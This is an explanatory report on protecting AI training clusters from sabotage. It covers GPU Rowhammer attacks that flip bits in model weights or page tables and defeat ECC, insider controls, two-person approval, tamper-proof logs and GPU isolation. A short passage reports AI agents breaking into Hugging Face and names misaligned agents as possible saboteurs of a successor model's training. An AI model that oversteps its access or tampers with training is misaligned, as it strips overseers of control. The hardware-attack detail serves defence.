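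For a shared cluster, the most important difference from GPUHammer is that the attacker needs no victim on the same GPU. Giving each user a whole GPU stops one user from flipping bits in another's weights, but it does not stop a user from taking over the host. Many servers hold eight GPUs, so if eight users have one each, a user who takes over the host can reach the other seven jobs. Large training jobs that fill whole servers do not share them with other users, but they still depend on other servers and accounts. For example, someone with root on a shared laboratory machine could collect its users' passwords for a better-protected cluster.

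### Changing the library instead of the weights

The GPUBreach team used its access to GPU memory to steal encryption keys and read a language model's weights. It also sabotaged image classification in a way no earlier GPU experiment had. Lin and colleagues changed a single branch (an instruction that decides which step comes next) in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for the matrix calculations on which most models rely, without altering the models' weights. The change reduced accuracy from as much as 80 per cent to zero.

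Like fast16, the attack altered a program in memory and left its stored file intact. The weights were also unchanged, both on disk and in the working copy, so an operator who followed Banerjee and Aarne's advice to compare a served model's weights with a reference hash would have found nothing wrong. Reloading the weights would probably not have helped, because the damage was in the library. The operator would have had to restart the whole program.

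The team calls this stealthier than damaging weights. The change itself is better hidden, but people would soon notice a model that gets every answer wrong. An attacker with the same access could presumably make a milder change, as fast16 did, but the team did not demonstrate this. The experiment also covered only finished models answering requests, so it does not show what an altered library would do to a model in training.

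### How ECC repairs an error, and when it makes one worse

All three April attacks fail if ECC repairs the flips before the GPU uses the damaged entry. ECC allows only some patterns of stored bits. A simple code protects a single bit by storing it four times, so 0 becomes 0000, 1 becomes 1111, and any other pattern must contain an error.

If the memory returns 0001, that is one change from the valid pattern 0000 and three from 1111, so the hardware assumes the smaller number of errors and restores 0000. If it returns 0011, both valid patterns are two changes away, so the hardware reports an error that it cannot repair. But if three bits of 0000 have flipped, the memory returns 0111, which is only one change from 1111. The hardware then flips the remaining bit, returns a 1 instead of the original 0, and logs a successful repair. If all four bits flip, the result is a valid pattern and the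 hardware logs nothing.

Real memory uses far fewer extra bits by making each one depend on many bits of data, but any two valid patterns still differ in at least four places. Engineers call this SECDED, for single-error correction, double-error detection. With longer patterns, the hardware reports some triple errors, but others resemble a single error and cause it to change a fourth bit that was correct.

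NVIDIA does not publish its error-correcting code. From errors observed on an A6000, GPUThor concludes that the card protects every 16 bytes of data with eight extra bits. A textbook SECDED code would need nine for that much data, so the real design may differ in some detail. Bit flips do harm only if two or three land in the same 16 bytes.

### GPUThor: more flips, and therefore more double flips

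GPUThor's advance was in the number of bit flips. With ECC off, *GPUThor* reports roughly 377,000 flips per gigabyte on the RTX A5000, 114,000 on the A6000, 75,000 on the A4500 and 73,000 on the A4000, all workstation cards. The best-known attack on DDR4 memory in PCs reached about 550,000. The GPU figures are projections, because the researchers searched only four banks per card, or between a quarter and half a gigabyte.

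The paper's largest comparisons are between different cards. Its claim of 23,500 times as many flips as GPUHammer compares the A5000, the most vulnerable of the four cards, with GPUHammer's results on an A6000. On the A6000 alone, with the same memory, the increase is about 7,000-fold. The claimed 500-fold increase over GDDRHammer likewise falls to about 150-fold. Both are still very large increases within about a year.

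At the A6000's rate, about one bit in 75,000 can flip. If these weak cells were spread evenly, a language model with 8 billion BF16 weights would cover about 1.7 million of them, and about 100,000 of its weights would have their top exponent bit in a weak cell. Not all of those bits would flip in the harmful direction, but an attacker who only wanted to wreck the model would no longer need much luck. This is an estimate from the flip rate, not a result from an attack on such a model.

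The higher rate also made taking over the host faster. The team repeated the GPUBreach takeover on all four cards with ECC off. It took from 7 minutes on the A5000 to almost 22 hours on the A6000 with GPUHammer's method of producing flips, and about a minute on each card with GPUThor's.

ECC would have repaired nearly all of these flips, but a few shared a protected block with another flip. If *n* flips fall at random among *w* protected blocks, about *n*²/2*w* of the blocks will contain two. On the A6000, roughly 57,000 flips fell among 33.5 million blocks, which gives an expected 49 double flips. The researchers found 53. Ten times as many flips therefore produce a hundred times as many double flips. GPUHammer's eight flips would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of producing one, so it was reasonable in 2025 to regard ECC as a sufficient defence.

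Across the four cards, the researchers counted 387 double flips and two triple flips within 16-byte blocks. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double flips and both triple flips.

### What happened with ECC on

The researchers could test ECC only on their own A6000, because they rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that kept ECC off and did not let them enable it. Results for those three cards with ECC on are therefore predictions. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says the attack gives a root shell on all four cards with ECC enabled, but the paper reports this only for the A6000.

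Crashes were by far the most frequent result. The search of four banks produced 94 errors that ECC detected but could not repair, about one an hour. Each error stopped every program on the GPU and left the card unusable until a reset. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026) gives one reset every two hours, half the paper's rate. The team calculates that an attacker could keep the card out of service for about 5.5 hours a day, using a recovery time of about 20 minutes from earlier research on cloud systems. It estimates a crash every 20 minutes for the A5000.

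The attack can also make a card look defective. After an error of this kind, the GPU normally replaces the affected memory row with a spare, but each bank has only eight spares. The ninth error sets a flag that entitles the owner to a replacement card, and the A6000 reached that point within 18 hours. During the search, the team rewrote the card's stored records to stop it from replacing rows, which an ordinary user presumably could not do. A real attacker might therefore cause crashes more or less often than once an hour.

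On a shared GPU, such a crash stops everyone's work. It could also interrupt a training job spread over many servers, because losing one GPU usually forces the job to resume from a checkpoint. But an attacker would first need to run code on one of the job's GPUs, and anyone who can do that could stop the program more easily, as the ByteDance intern admits having done. The advantage of using Rowhammer would be that the crash looks like the result of faulty memory.

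Silent corruption happened once, when three bits flipped in the same block. ECC changed a fourth bit and logged the error as corrected, so the program carried on with wrong data. This is the first demonstration that Rowhammer can cause a GPU's ECC to pass corrupt data as valid. But a search lasting days, over about 1 per cent of the card's memory, produced only one such error, which gives an attacker almost no choice of which weight to damage. Such an error is much more dangerous in a page table, where one can be enough for an attack to succeed.

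The team gained control of the host in two ways. Using the silent error, the team applied the GPUBreach method unchanged and obtained root with both ECC and the IOMMU on. The detected errors worked only with the IOMMU off, because the system stops the programs on the GPU about 10 milliseconds after detecting an error. That is enough time to take over an unprotected host but too little for GPUBreach's longer route. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 fell where an attacker could use them. Finding suitable errors took about four days, and the takeover itself took under two minutes.

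The result against both protections rests on a single error on one card. It shows that the combination can fail, but it is too little evidence to estimate how often the attack would succeed on another A6000. The result with the IOMMU off is better supported, since the same card had 26 usable errors.

### The A100, HBM and GDDR7

None of the four attacks has been shown to work on the GPUs in large training clusters. *GPUThor* tested its method on a gigabyte of memory on several other cards and found no bit flips. These included four data-centre GPUs, the A30 with HBM2 memory and the A10, L4 and L40 with GDDR6, as well as the RTX 4090, the laptop RTX 3080 and NVIDIA's newer Ada workstation cards. It suggests that these cards may have defences that a more elaborate attack could overcome, or that they may not be vulnerable.

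The paper's claims about the A100 are inferences from the chip's design. The A100 and later data-centre GPUs can confine a detected error to the program that encountered it, which would make it harder to crash other people's jobs. They still use SECDED ECC, so three bit flips in one block could get past it. But an attacker would first have to produce flips on an A100, which GPUHammer failed to do.

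The argument for HBM3, the memory in the H100, and for GDDR7 is again by analogy. Both have an extra layer of error correction inside the memory chip. Researchers have defeated a similar layer in DDR5, the current generation of PC memory, so the GPUThor team expects that multiple bit flips could defeat it on GPUs as well. Lin and colleagues write that this layer may reduce the threat without removing it. They also cite a 2025 NVIDIA notice as indicating that Hopper and Blackwell, the generations after the A100, may be affected. The notice is a reason for caution, but it does not demonstrate that an attack works on either generation.

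These negative results may not last. By July 2025, researchers had publicly reported eight bit flips on the A6000, and thirteen months later a related team found tens of thousands in a search of the same size. For now, a developer training on HBM has more reason for confidence than one relying on ECC alone to protect a GDDR6 card.

### NVIDIA's guidance

In July 2025, NVIDIA advised switching on error correction (ECC). According to TechSpot, Hopper and Blackwell cards with error correction inside the memory chip use it automatically. When the GPUBreach team reported its attack on 11 November 2025, NVIDIA replied that it might update its notice. The team also informed Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and Google paid a $600 reward.

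NVIDIA's response to GPUThor went further. The researchers reported the attack on 29 April 2026, and NVIDIA asked them to keep it confidential until 25 August. The Next Web dates NVIDIA's new security notice to 21 August. According to a summary that the research consortium OSG sent its members on 25 August, NVIDIA now recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together and advises owners not to treat ECC as a complete defence. It also advises them to use data-centre products where they need more assurance, to review how users share GPUs, and to watch for memory errors, unexpected resets and replaced memory rows.

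ECC stops the April attacks as demonstrated. The IOMMU stops the host takeovers in GDDRHammer and GeForge, and GPUThor's takeover through detected errors. NVIDIA says that a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the route to the host. "Substantially limit" is the accurate description, since GPUThor's silent error led to root access with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU protects only the host, so a model on a shared card still depends on ECC and on keeping other users away from its memory.

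The advice about monitoring is sound but has gaps. With ECC on, an attack like GPUThor causes a great many repaired errors before it achieves anything, so an unusual rise in them is a useful warning. However, *GPUThor* reports that the card's count of repaired errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand and then largely stops rising. Silent errors also do not trigger the replacement of a memory row.

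OSG notes that a driver update cannot fully fix a weakness in the memory chips, and that the attack has no CVE number, the identifier administrators usually use to track flaws. It tells its members to list their GPU models and memory types. Its pool has included the A10 and the RTX 2080 Ti, which both use GDDR6, but NVIDIA has not confirmed that either is vulnerable, and GPUThor produced no bit flips on the A10.

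Some users cannot follow the advice to turn on ECC. The GPUThor team rented its A4000, A4500 and A5000 from a provider that gave customers no way to do so, and the team informed the provider. The researchers plan to publish their code on 15 November 2026, after which an attacker will need much less expertise to try it on a card with ECC off.

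## Controls on who can run code

Some strong defences against theft are useless against sabotage, because a saboteur doesn't need to get anything out of the cluster. One such defence is a limit on outgoing data. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes in BF16, so copying it out at 1 gigabyte an hour would take about twelve weeks, giving the operator plenty of time to notice. The limit wouldn't stop a saboteur from sending in a harmful change to a training script, which may be only one line long.

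To prevent sabotage, an operator has to control who may run code on the cluster, who may change the code that other people run, and who must approve those changes. Most of these controls are standard in computer security. They work better against people with no legitimate reason to access the model than against people whose job is to change it.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), is a common starting point. It defines five security levels for frontier models. Each level consists of the minimum measures needed against a certain class of attacker, including all the measures from lower levels. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies.

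| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Measures that also limit sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | least privilege, multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | hardware security keys, logs of all sensitive actions, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates and insiders | approval by several people, checks against a reference configuration, an insider-threat programme |
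| SL4 | leading state hackers in their standard operations | only approved programs may run, logs protected by hardware |
| SL5 | the most capable states in their top-priority operations | supervised physical access, software only from in-house or extremely reliable sources |

RAND designed its security levels (SLs) to protect against theft and did not address integrity or availability. Defences against insiders begin at SL3, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system that has only reached SL2. A developer at SL2 may therefore have hardly any protection against its own staff, even if its defences against outsiders are excellent. In 2024, RAND believed that no one could achieve SL5.

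Some measures against theft could make sabotage easier. RAND recommends that developers keep the weights in a small number of closely watched places, because every extra copy is another target. But a developer whose weights have been damaged needs a clean copy, preferably one that the saboteur could not reach. SL5 also forbids any backup method of recovering lost encryption keys, so an insider who destroyed a key might make the weights permanently unreadable. A developer guarding against both theft and sabotage needs spare copies under different administrators, each protected as well as the original.

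A more recent RAND report applies the levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, which are harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) turns the top level into a standard for AI data centres. Neither is mainly about sabotage. Banerjee and Aarne's proposal for integrity versions of SL3, SL4 and SL5 is more relevant to it. The lowest would have to withstand about ten professionals with up to $1 million, and the highest a thousand people with close to $1 billion. The proposal is only an outline, and they want the US standards agency NIST to work out the measures.

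### Least privilege and separate clusters

Least privilege means that each account has only the rights its owner needs for work. NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security* (2024) applies this to a large cluster by dividing it into four zones: login, management, computing and storage. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) contains NIST's draft rules for each zone. Only administrators may enter the management zone, and they use a path separate from ordinary users' connections. Users may reach only the computing servers that the scheduler has assigned to them. Administrators who also run experiments need a second, ordinary account for that, so that a malicious library in an experiment does not run as root.

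Least privilege would have denied the ByteDance intern the administrator rights that his former colleagues accuse him of misusing. It would not stop an engineer who works on the training run, because that engineer needs permission to change the training code, and that permission is enough to ruin the run. It can reduce the number of people who have this permission, but not to zero.

A company can keep many people from accessing its most valuable jobs by training and serving its main models on a separate production cluster. Researchers can then test their ideas elsewhere without being able to submit anything to the production machines. However, the two clusters often share a login service, a code repository or a team of administrators, and an attacker may use any of these to get from one cluster to the other. Successful research code also eventually moves to production, along with any harmful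 change hidden in it.

NIST warns that, depending on how the operator has set up a cluster, root access on one computing server may be equivalent to root access on every system in the cluster. The usual assumption that a compromised server endangers only its own jobs therefore needs checking on each cluster.

A coding agent typically works with the rights of the employee who starts it, so it may be able to change whatever that employee can. Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned AI agents among the possible attackers but think that current models probably cannot tamper with a successor's training. That apparent limit is a weak reason to give agents broad rights, given that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. When an employee needs a second person's approval, the employee's own agent should not count as that person.

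### Logins and temporary rights

A phishing site imitates a real login page and passes on whatever the victim types, including one-time codes. A hardware security key resists this because its response works only for the real site's address, so the fake site receives nothing it can use elsewhere. RAND lists such keys at SL2 for sensitive actions involving the weights. Submitting a job to the production cluster or changing a shared library is just as sensitive when the threat is sabotage.

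The key protects the login but not the session that follows. The NIST draft by Guo and colleagues requires multi-factor login when people enter the cluster or change identity, but lets them move between its servers without another check. It also notes that operators often set sessions never to expire, because logging people out would interrupt long-running work. An intruder who controls an employee's computer can wait for the employee to log in and then use the open session. As an example of how such computers become vulnerable, RAND cites the breach of LastPass, a password manager, which began through a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The flaw had been fixed more than two years earlier.

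Secure logins don't protect a service that doesn't require one, as the exposed Ray dashboards showed. They also don't hinder an insider, who can log in with valid credentials.

Many administrators have root access all the time but need it only occasionally. With temporary rights, they request it for a particular task and lose it after a few hours. An administrator who needs root for two hours a week would then have it about 1 per cent of the time, so a stolen account would usually be much less useful. An intruder could still request the rights in the administrator's name, so each request should require a fresh login and a reason that somebody can verify.

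Two hours is more than enough time to install a program that acts later, as Davis Lu's kill switch and fast16's driver did. The operator should therefore check what has changed on the server when an administrator's rights expire. RAND's SL3 includes frequent comparisons with a "gold image", a reference copy of how the system should be configured. This can expose an added driver or an altered library on disk. It will miss a change that exists only in memory, but restarting the server from the reference copy would normally remove that change.

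### Reviewing and signing what runs

Operators can configure a production cluster to run only reviewed code. After a colleague reviews a developer's proposed change, an automated system builds a job image (a container image with the program and its libraries). It then adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Each server checks the signature before it starts the job, and the check fails if someone has altered the image since it was signed.

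Allowing only signed container images to run would block stored images into which someone had slipped an altered library, as well as the unapproved images that Wiz's container escapes relied on. But a signature shows only where an image came from and that it has not changed since. If a reviewer overlooks a harmful line of code, the build system will still sign the image, and anyone who controls the build system can have any image signed.

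Reviewers also cannot read all the code that a program depends on. NIST mentions a data-mining program that depends on 150 other pieces of software. RAND recommends at SL3 that code with access to the weights use as little outside code as possible. At SL4, it requires all software to meet level 3 of SLSA, a framework for securing how software is built and documenting its origin. Meeting that level makes it harder to swap a library unnoticed, but does not establish that the library's own developers are honest.

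Much of what determines the result of a training run may lie outside the image. The job also loads data, checkpoints and a settings file that controls, for example, how far the weights move at each step. Changing a setting can spoil a run without touching any signed code, so the review has to cover settings too. The job should load only checkpoints whose origin it can verify. These checks don't protect a running program from someone who can alter its memory.

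Guo and colleagues write that a list of permitted software may be impractical on a research cluster where users develop their own programs, because the list would need constant updating. Their draft also limits integrity checks to system software, excluding whatever users install themselves. Those limits make sense for a university, where hundreds of people run different experiments. But a long production run uses a small and fairly stable set of programs, and exempting user-installed software there would leave the most important code unchecked.

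### Two-person approval in numbers

Two-person approval means that a sensitive action takes effect only when a second authorised person agrees. RAND includes it at SL3, and Banerjee and Aarne recommend it for changing training data and deploying a new model. NIST's guidance is less demanding. The draft overlay lists 288 controls, including staff screening and separation of duties, but omits all the dual-authorisation options in NIST's full catalogue. The final edition, which Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) published in May, still starts from NIST's baseline for systems of moderate importance. An operator can probably follow it closely and still let an administrator change any server alone.

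To see how much the rule achieves, suppose 500 people are allowed to submit jobs to a cluster and another 40 administer it with root access on every server. Twenty of the 500 develop a particular model and can change its code. The table counts the people who could damage a running job of that model without anyone's help. The rows for shared GPUs assume the GPUs are vulnerable to attacks such as GPUBreach.

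| Arrangement | Users | Administrators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own servers, no approval | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Own servers, approval for administrators | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Own servers, approval for administrators and for code changes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared GPUs, no approval | 500 | 40 | 540 |
| Shared GPUs, approval for administrators | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Shared GPUs, approval for administrators and for code changes | 500 | 0 | 500 |

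Requiring approval for administrators' actions reduces the number of people who could act alone by two-thirds if the model has its own servers, but by only 7 per cent if it runs on shared GPUs. A user on a shared GPU can attack another job's memory by submitting an ordinary job, without changing the model's code or asking an administrator for anything. Reviewing the model's code does not help against this, so 500 people could still act alone until the operator either separates the jobs or reviews every program. This mainly concerns small models in everyday service.

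The rule also hinders intruders. Suppose that each account has a 1 per cent chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the others. An intruder then has a more than 99 per cent chance of getting at least one of 500 ordinary accounts, a 33 per cent chance of getting at least one of the 40 administrator accounts, and a 6 per cent chance of getting at least two of them. Real thefts are not independent, because one phishing campaign or one stolen password store can yield several accounts, so the advantage of requiring two administrators is smaller than these figures suggest.

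The zeros in the table also assume that approval works as intended. Forty administrators form 780 possible pairs, and any pair could conspire, although a shared grudge is less likely than an individual one. Colleagues who approve requests without reading them are probably a more common problem. And if an approval covers an hour of root access rather than a specific command, the administrator who requested it can run any command during that hour.

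Someone must also maintain the approval system, and if three of the 40 administrators can switch it off or add approvers without a second signature, each of them can still act alone. Senior managers may be able to as well. Banerjee and Aarne write that executives often have authority to override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need and may influence the review of their own actions. Changes to the approval system should therefore also require a second signature, and the requirement should apply to everyone in the company.

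### Logs that administrators cannot erase

A log records who did what and when, but someone with root access can delete entries stored on the server where the action took place. Operators can prevent this by immediately sending each entry to a separate system that accepts new entries but does not allow changes, and by giving that system different administrators. At SL4, RAND adds hardware protection for the logs and automated searches for unusual patterns in them.

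Large clusters produce so many log entries that operators have to choose which to keep. Guo and colleagues recommend the most detailed logging for the management zone and the least for the computing zone, and they warn against cutting records of administrators' actions. These priorities suit an operator who fears an intruder taking over the whole cluster, but are less suitable for finding a saboteur among the ordinary users, whose code runs in the computing zone. Diskless servers need particular care because they have nowhere to keep their log entries if the central logging service fails.

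Even a complete log of commands may show only that an authorised engineer started an authorised program. Investigators would need a record of the training to find out what the program did to the weights. Banerjee and Aarne suggest saving the weights, the corrections and the data at each step, but expect this to cause serious storage problems. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes in BF16, so saving only its weights at each of 100,000 steps would fill 1,600 terabytes, and a frontier model would need far more.

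Logs are most useful once somebody suspects sabotage. According to the former colleagues, the login records in the ByteDance case helped only after a team member had found the altered code. Logs can also deter people who know they cannot erase them, but do little to deter an intruder in another country who is using an employee's name.

### When people leave

Employers usually disable a departing employee's account, but the person may still know shared passwords, hold access keys for automated services or have jobs in the scheduler's queue. The employer has to change a shared password whenever someone who uses it leaves. Personal accounts and short-lived keys make it much easier to remove a departing employee's access.

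Closing an account does not necessarily stop the programs it started. The NIST draft by Guo and colleagues notes that most jobs on a large cluster can continue after the user's connection ends, and advises operators not to log out people whose jobs are still running. This is convenient for honest researchers, but code started by someone who has since left may keep running for days. The operator has to look for such jobs separately and decide whether to stop them or transfer them to a colleague.

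Lu's kill switch went off when his employer disabled his account, so the order of these steps matters. An employer that has reason to distrust someone should search for scheduled programs and recent changes under that person's name before disabling the account, or at least have clean copies of the critical systems ready. Waiting too long gives the suspect more time to do harm. The employer can reduce this risk by first withdrawing the person's rights to change production systems while leaving the basic account in place, though Lu began his sabotage after his employer had done something similar.

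### Vetting staff

Background checks can reveal false qualifications, relevant convictions or undisclosed ties to a foreign government, but they are little help in predicting how someone will react to a later disappointment. Lu had worked for his employer for about eleven years before the reorganisation that prosecutors link to his sabotage. RAND therefore combines hiring checks with a continuing insider-threat programme at SL3, and adds occasional integrity tests of employees at SL4.

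Sabotage is hard to predict because saboteurs are rare. Suppose one of the 540 people in the example intends to do harm, and a screening method detects 90 per cent of such people while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the others. It would probably flag the saboteur, but it would also flag about 27 innocent people. A flagged person would have only about a 3 per cent chance of being the saboteur. That might justify a closer look at what the person can access, but not a dismissal.

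The law also limits how employers may screen staff. American employers generally may not reject people because of their national origin, and European data protection law restricts the use of criminal records. Screening by nationality would also cast suspicion on many honest researchers, since the field recruits worldwide, and it would miss domestic employees with a grievance. Monitoring can do harm too, if staff feel accused and stop reporting mistakes that the security team needs to hear about. Rules that apply equally to everyone with the same access, such as two-person approval, avoid most of these problems because they don't require the company to guess who is dangerous.

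Criminal law provides some deterrence, but it is unclear which cases it covers. Banerjee and Aarne write that the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. They expect prosecutors to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in other cases, but know of no case that tests it against an employee who subverted a model through legitimate access. Lu's conviction suggests that someone who crashes servers cannot use a valid account as a defence. Proving that an employee deliberately made a model slightly worse would be harder, because a bad change to training code can be an honest mistake.

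### What developers promise and what others can check

AI companies have described their security mainly in voluntary policies that require stronger protection as their models become more capable. RAND observed in 2024 that these policies did not yet include concrete plans for security measures. It published its lists partly to fill that gap, but emphasised that they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Banerjee and Aarne wrote in 2026 that the security of AI infrastructure remained "significantly underdeveloped", and that friction keeps the industry from adopting many of the measures they recommend. They do not say which developers use which controls.

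A company's statement about its controls may address theft but not sabotage, so outsiders should check it for both. For example, a developer may truthfully say that two people must approve access to model weights. If the rule covers only copying the stored file, one administrator may still be able to replace a driver on the servers where the model runs. Outsiders also couldn't tell from this statement how many people are exempt, whether the rule applies during emergencies, or whether it covers the training cluster or only the finished model.

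Independent tests can be a better way to answer such questions than policies. RAND calls for outside reviews from SL2 upwards, and at SL3 for an elite external team that also attempts insider attacks. Banerjee and Aarne propose exercises led by the US government, starting with one or two volunteer companies. Intelligence specialists would try to break into the infrastructure, and security firms would separately try to damage or subvert a model. The firms would start with full access and lose some of it in each round, to find out how much protection the developer needs to make the attacks fail.

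The exercises against models would run on separate test systems, because an attack on a real training run could corrupt it irreversibly and waste millions of dollars. Banerjee and Aarne admit that this may not be realistic enough. Tests on a separate system can show whether the planned controls work, but not who has gained extra permissions on the production cluster over the years. To find that out, the testers would also have to inspect the real accounts and try to exceed their limits without doing harm. The government would keep the results secret and share only anonymous lessons, so customers and the public would still have to rely on a company's own account of how well it did.

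### The cost to research

The main objection to these controls is that they slow research. A team that tries many small changes a day cannot wait for approval of each one, and a company that imposes such delays may fall behind competitors that don't. NIST writes that users of large clusters may value security only to the extent that it does not significantly slow the system and impede research. People may also try to get around a control they find too cumbersome, for example by sharing an account, which would leave the cluster less secure than a milder rule would.

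Experts disagree about how much these controls would disrupt work. At the two highest security levels, RAND's interviewees disagreed most about measures likely to harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Some insisted that the model weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell sharply, perhaps to the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. These judgements are based on experience rather than measurements of lost research time. Banerjee and Aarne expect that dividing knowledge among teams would lower productivity, might make the filters for training data worse, and would concentrate power in the few people who still understood the whole system.

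The staff time a control requires depends on how many actions it covers. If each of the 40 administrators in the example makes five sensitive changes a week, and a colleague needs ten minutes to check each one, the checks take about 33 hours a week, slightly less than one full-time job. By contrast, spending five minutes on each of the roughly 7,200 jobs that users of Meta's larger research cluster submitted every day would take 600 hours a day, or 75 people working eight-hour shifts. A developer can therefore closely check administrators and its main training run, while leaving small experiments on a separate cluster largely unchecked.

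RAND suggests that people work with model weights through restricted software interfaces, which would let many of them keep working without direct access. To guard against sabotage, the interface would have to limit what people can change as well as what they can copy. A researcher might be able to test the model and adjust a few approved settings, but not run arbitrary code beside it. This works well for people who study a finished model, but less well for those who develop new training methods, who need to write arbitrary code.

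Requiring a second administrator is harder in an emergency. If a run on 10,000 GPUs stops at night and each GPU costs $2 an hour, waiting an hour for a second administrator costs $20,000. Many operators would let one person make the repair and have a colleague review it in the morning. But a saboteur could cause the emergency to get unsupervised access. Operators can avoid this by paying a second administrator to be on call, and for a run of this size the wages would be small compared with the cost of the idle machines.

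Sabotage also slows research. If the former ByteDance colleagues are right, their team lost weeks of work to it. A company cannot know whether it will ever be sabotaged, so it may reasonably refuse to burden every experiment with precautions. But that uncertainty is a weaker reason to let any of 40 administrators change the main training run alone, since preventing this would take about one extra member of staff.

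## Separating jobs and protecting GPU memory

Approval rules do not stop the 500 users in the example above from using an ordinary program to attack a model on a shared GPU. Stopping them requires a technical barrier between their jobs and the model's.

The table compares five ways of dividing GPUs among users. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and a hypervisor is the program that runs several virtual machines on one server. Confidential computing encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the server's administrators cannot read it.

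| Arrangement | Separate for each user | Still shared | Whom the user must trust | Cost in use of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-sharing | memory addresses | GPU, memory chips, driver, host | other users, administrators | little idle time |
| Whole GPU per job | GPU and its memory | driver, host | other users of the host, administrators | GPU idle whenever its job is |
| MIG (hardware partitions) | cores, cache, memory channels | driver, host, some parts of the chip | other users of the host, administrators | unused parts of a partition stay idle |
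| Virtual machine with its own GPU | GPU, driver, operating system | hypervisor, server | administrators | idle GPU, some overhead |
| Confidential virtual machine | the same, with encrypted memory | server, power, network | chip makers | idle GPU, slower transfers |

### Time-sharing and whole GPUs

Time-sharing makes the fullest use of a GPU because one user's program runs while another's waits. If five small services each need a GPU for 20 per cent of the time, they could in theory share one card. At $2 an hour, five cards cost $87,600 a year and one costs $17,520. The Next Web points out that newer cloud companies sell shared GPU time by the hour, so the researchers' advice not to share a card among strangers conflicts with those companies' business model.

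The risk also applies to programs that run on a GPU at the same time rather than taking turns. Lin and colleagues note in GPUHammer that some newer cloud services run several customers' small programs side by side on one GPU, which can also put their data in the same memory bank.

Giving each job a whole GPU stops other jobs from sharing it but, as GPUBreach showed, does not protect the host. *GPUThor* demonstrated a takeover with ECC on, assuming that the attacker had sole use of the card. The attacker may also be someone other than the job's owner, because downloaded models, packages that a training script fetches and AI agents can all bring untrusted code onto the card. An important model therefore needs to run on servers that no other job shares, as large training runs usually do.

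### Multi-Instance GPU

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides one chip into up to seven partitions. According to *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022), each partition gets its own routes across the chip, sections of cache, memory controllers and address lines to the memory.

Rowhammer disturbs only rows in the same bank as the rows the attacker opens. MIG gives each user separate memory channels, and every bank belongs to one channel. Lin and colleagues argue that MIG would have prevented GPUHammer, because the attacker could not have opened rows in the banks that held another user's weights.

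They did not test this, and it would have been difficult because the A6000 does not support MIG, while the A100 and A30, which do, have shown no bit flips. The argument also covers only attacks that need the victim's data nearby. GPUBreach corrupts the attacker's own page table, which would presumably lie inside the attacker's own partition. It is unknown whether the hardware would let a corrupted entry refer to memory outside that partition, but Lin and colleagues note that unified virtual memory, which the attack needs, is available under MIG.

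Some parts of the chip also remain shared. The 2024 survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* cites earlier work that showed MIG did not properly divide the cache that holds recent address translations. Programs in different partitions could use this cache to send each other data secretly.

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes further leaks on the GH200, an NVIDIA module that joins a processor and a GPU. The GPU counts how often a program uses each region of the host's memory. By default, the driver moves a region's data into the faster GPU memory after 256 accesses. All partitions share a limited number of counters, so a program can displace its neighbour's counters and learn about the neighbour's activity from whether its own data moves. The researchers sent about 8,500 bits per second between partitions this way, with a 1.5 per cent error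 rate, and could tell ten programs apart with 94 per cent accuracy. They also used delays in the shared driver to estimate how much text a language model was processing, with an average error of 4.6 tokens.

NVIDIA told the team that it does not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and customers who distrust each other do not share NVLink, its fast connection between chips. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack does not require a shared NVLink. Neither leak lets anyone change a neighbour's weights. Displacing counters might slow a neighbour by keeping its data in slower memory, but the experiments did not measure any slowdown. A saboteur could use the leak to learn when a particular kind of job is running.

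MIG uses the hardware better than giving every small job a whole GPU, but a job cannot use idle memory in another partition. An 80-gigabyte A100 divided into seven partitions provides 10 gigabytes in each. A model with 8 billion BF16 weights needs 16 gigabytes, so it would not fit in one partition even if the other six were empty.

### Virtual machines

Containers on one server share the GPU driver, so a flaw in it endangers all of them. A virtual machine has its own driver. If a customer rents a virtual machine with a whole GPU, a driver attack like GPUBreach's should give control of only that virtual machine, where the customer often has root already. Reaching the physical server would require another flaw in the hypervisor or the hardware. The container escapes that Wiz found should also be confined to the virtual machine. These conclusions are based on the design rather than on tests.

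NVIDIA's vGPU software can also divide one card among several virtual machines. Lin and colleagues write that GPUBreach does not work when these virtual GPUs take turns on a card, because that arrangement disables unified virtual memory. The users' data may still sit in the same memory chips, so a simpler attack on the weights remains conceivable. Nazaraliyev and colleagues report that vGPU does not support Arm processors such as the GH200's. They report that the strongest separation available on those systems is a MIG partition inside a container.

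Each virtual machine needs some memory and processor time for its own operating system. The two Meta research clusters described earlier did without them.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing largely protects a job from an administrator with root on the server, which ordinary virtual machines do not. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the host never holds, and prevents the host from altering that memory. NVIDIA extends this protection to the GPU and encrypts the data sent to it. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) notes that confidential computing on the H100 requires an AMD or Intel processor with a corresponding confidential computing feature, and a hypervisor that supports it.

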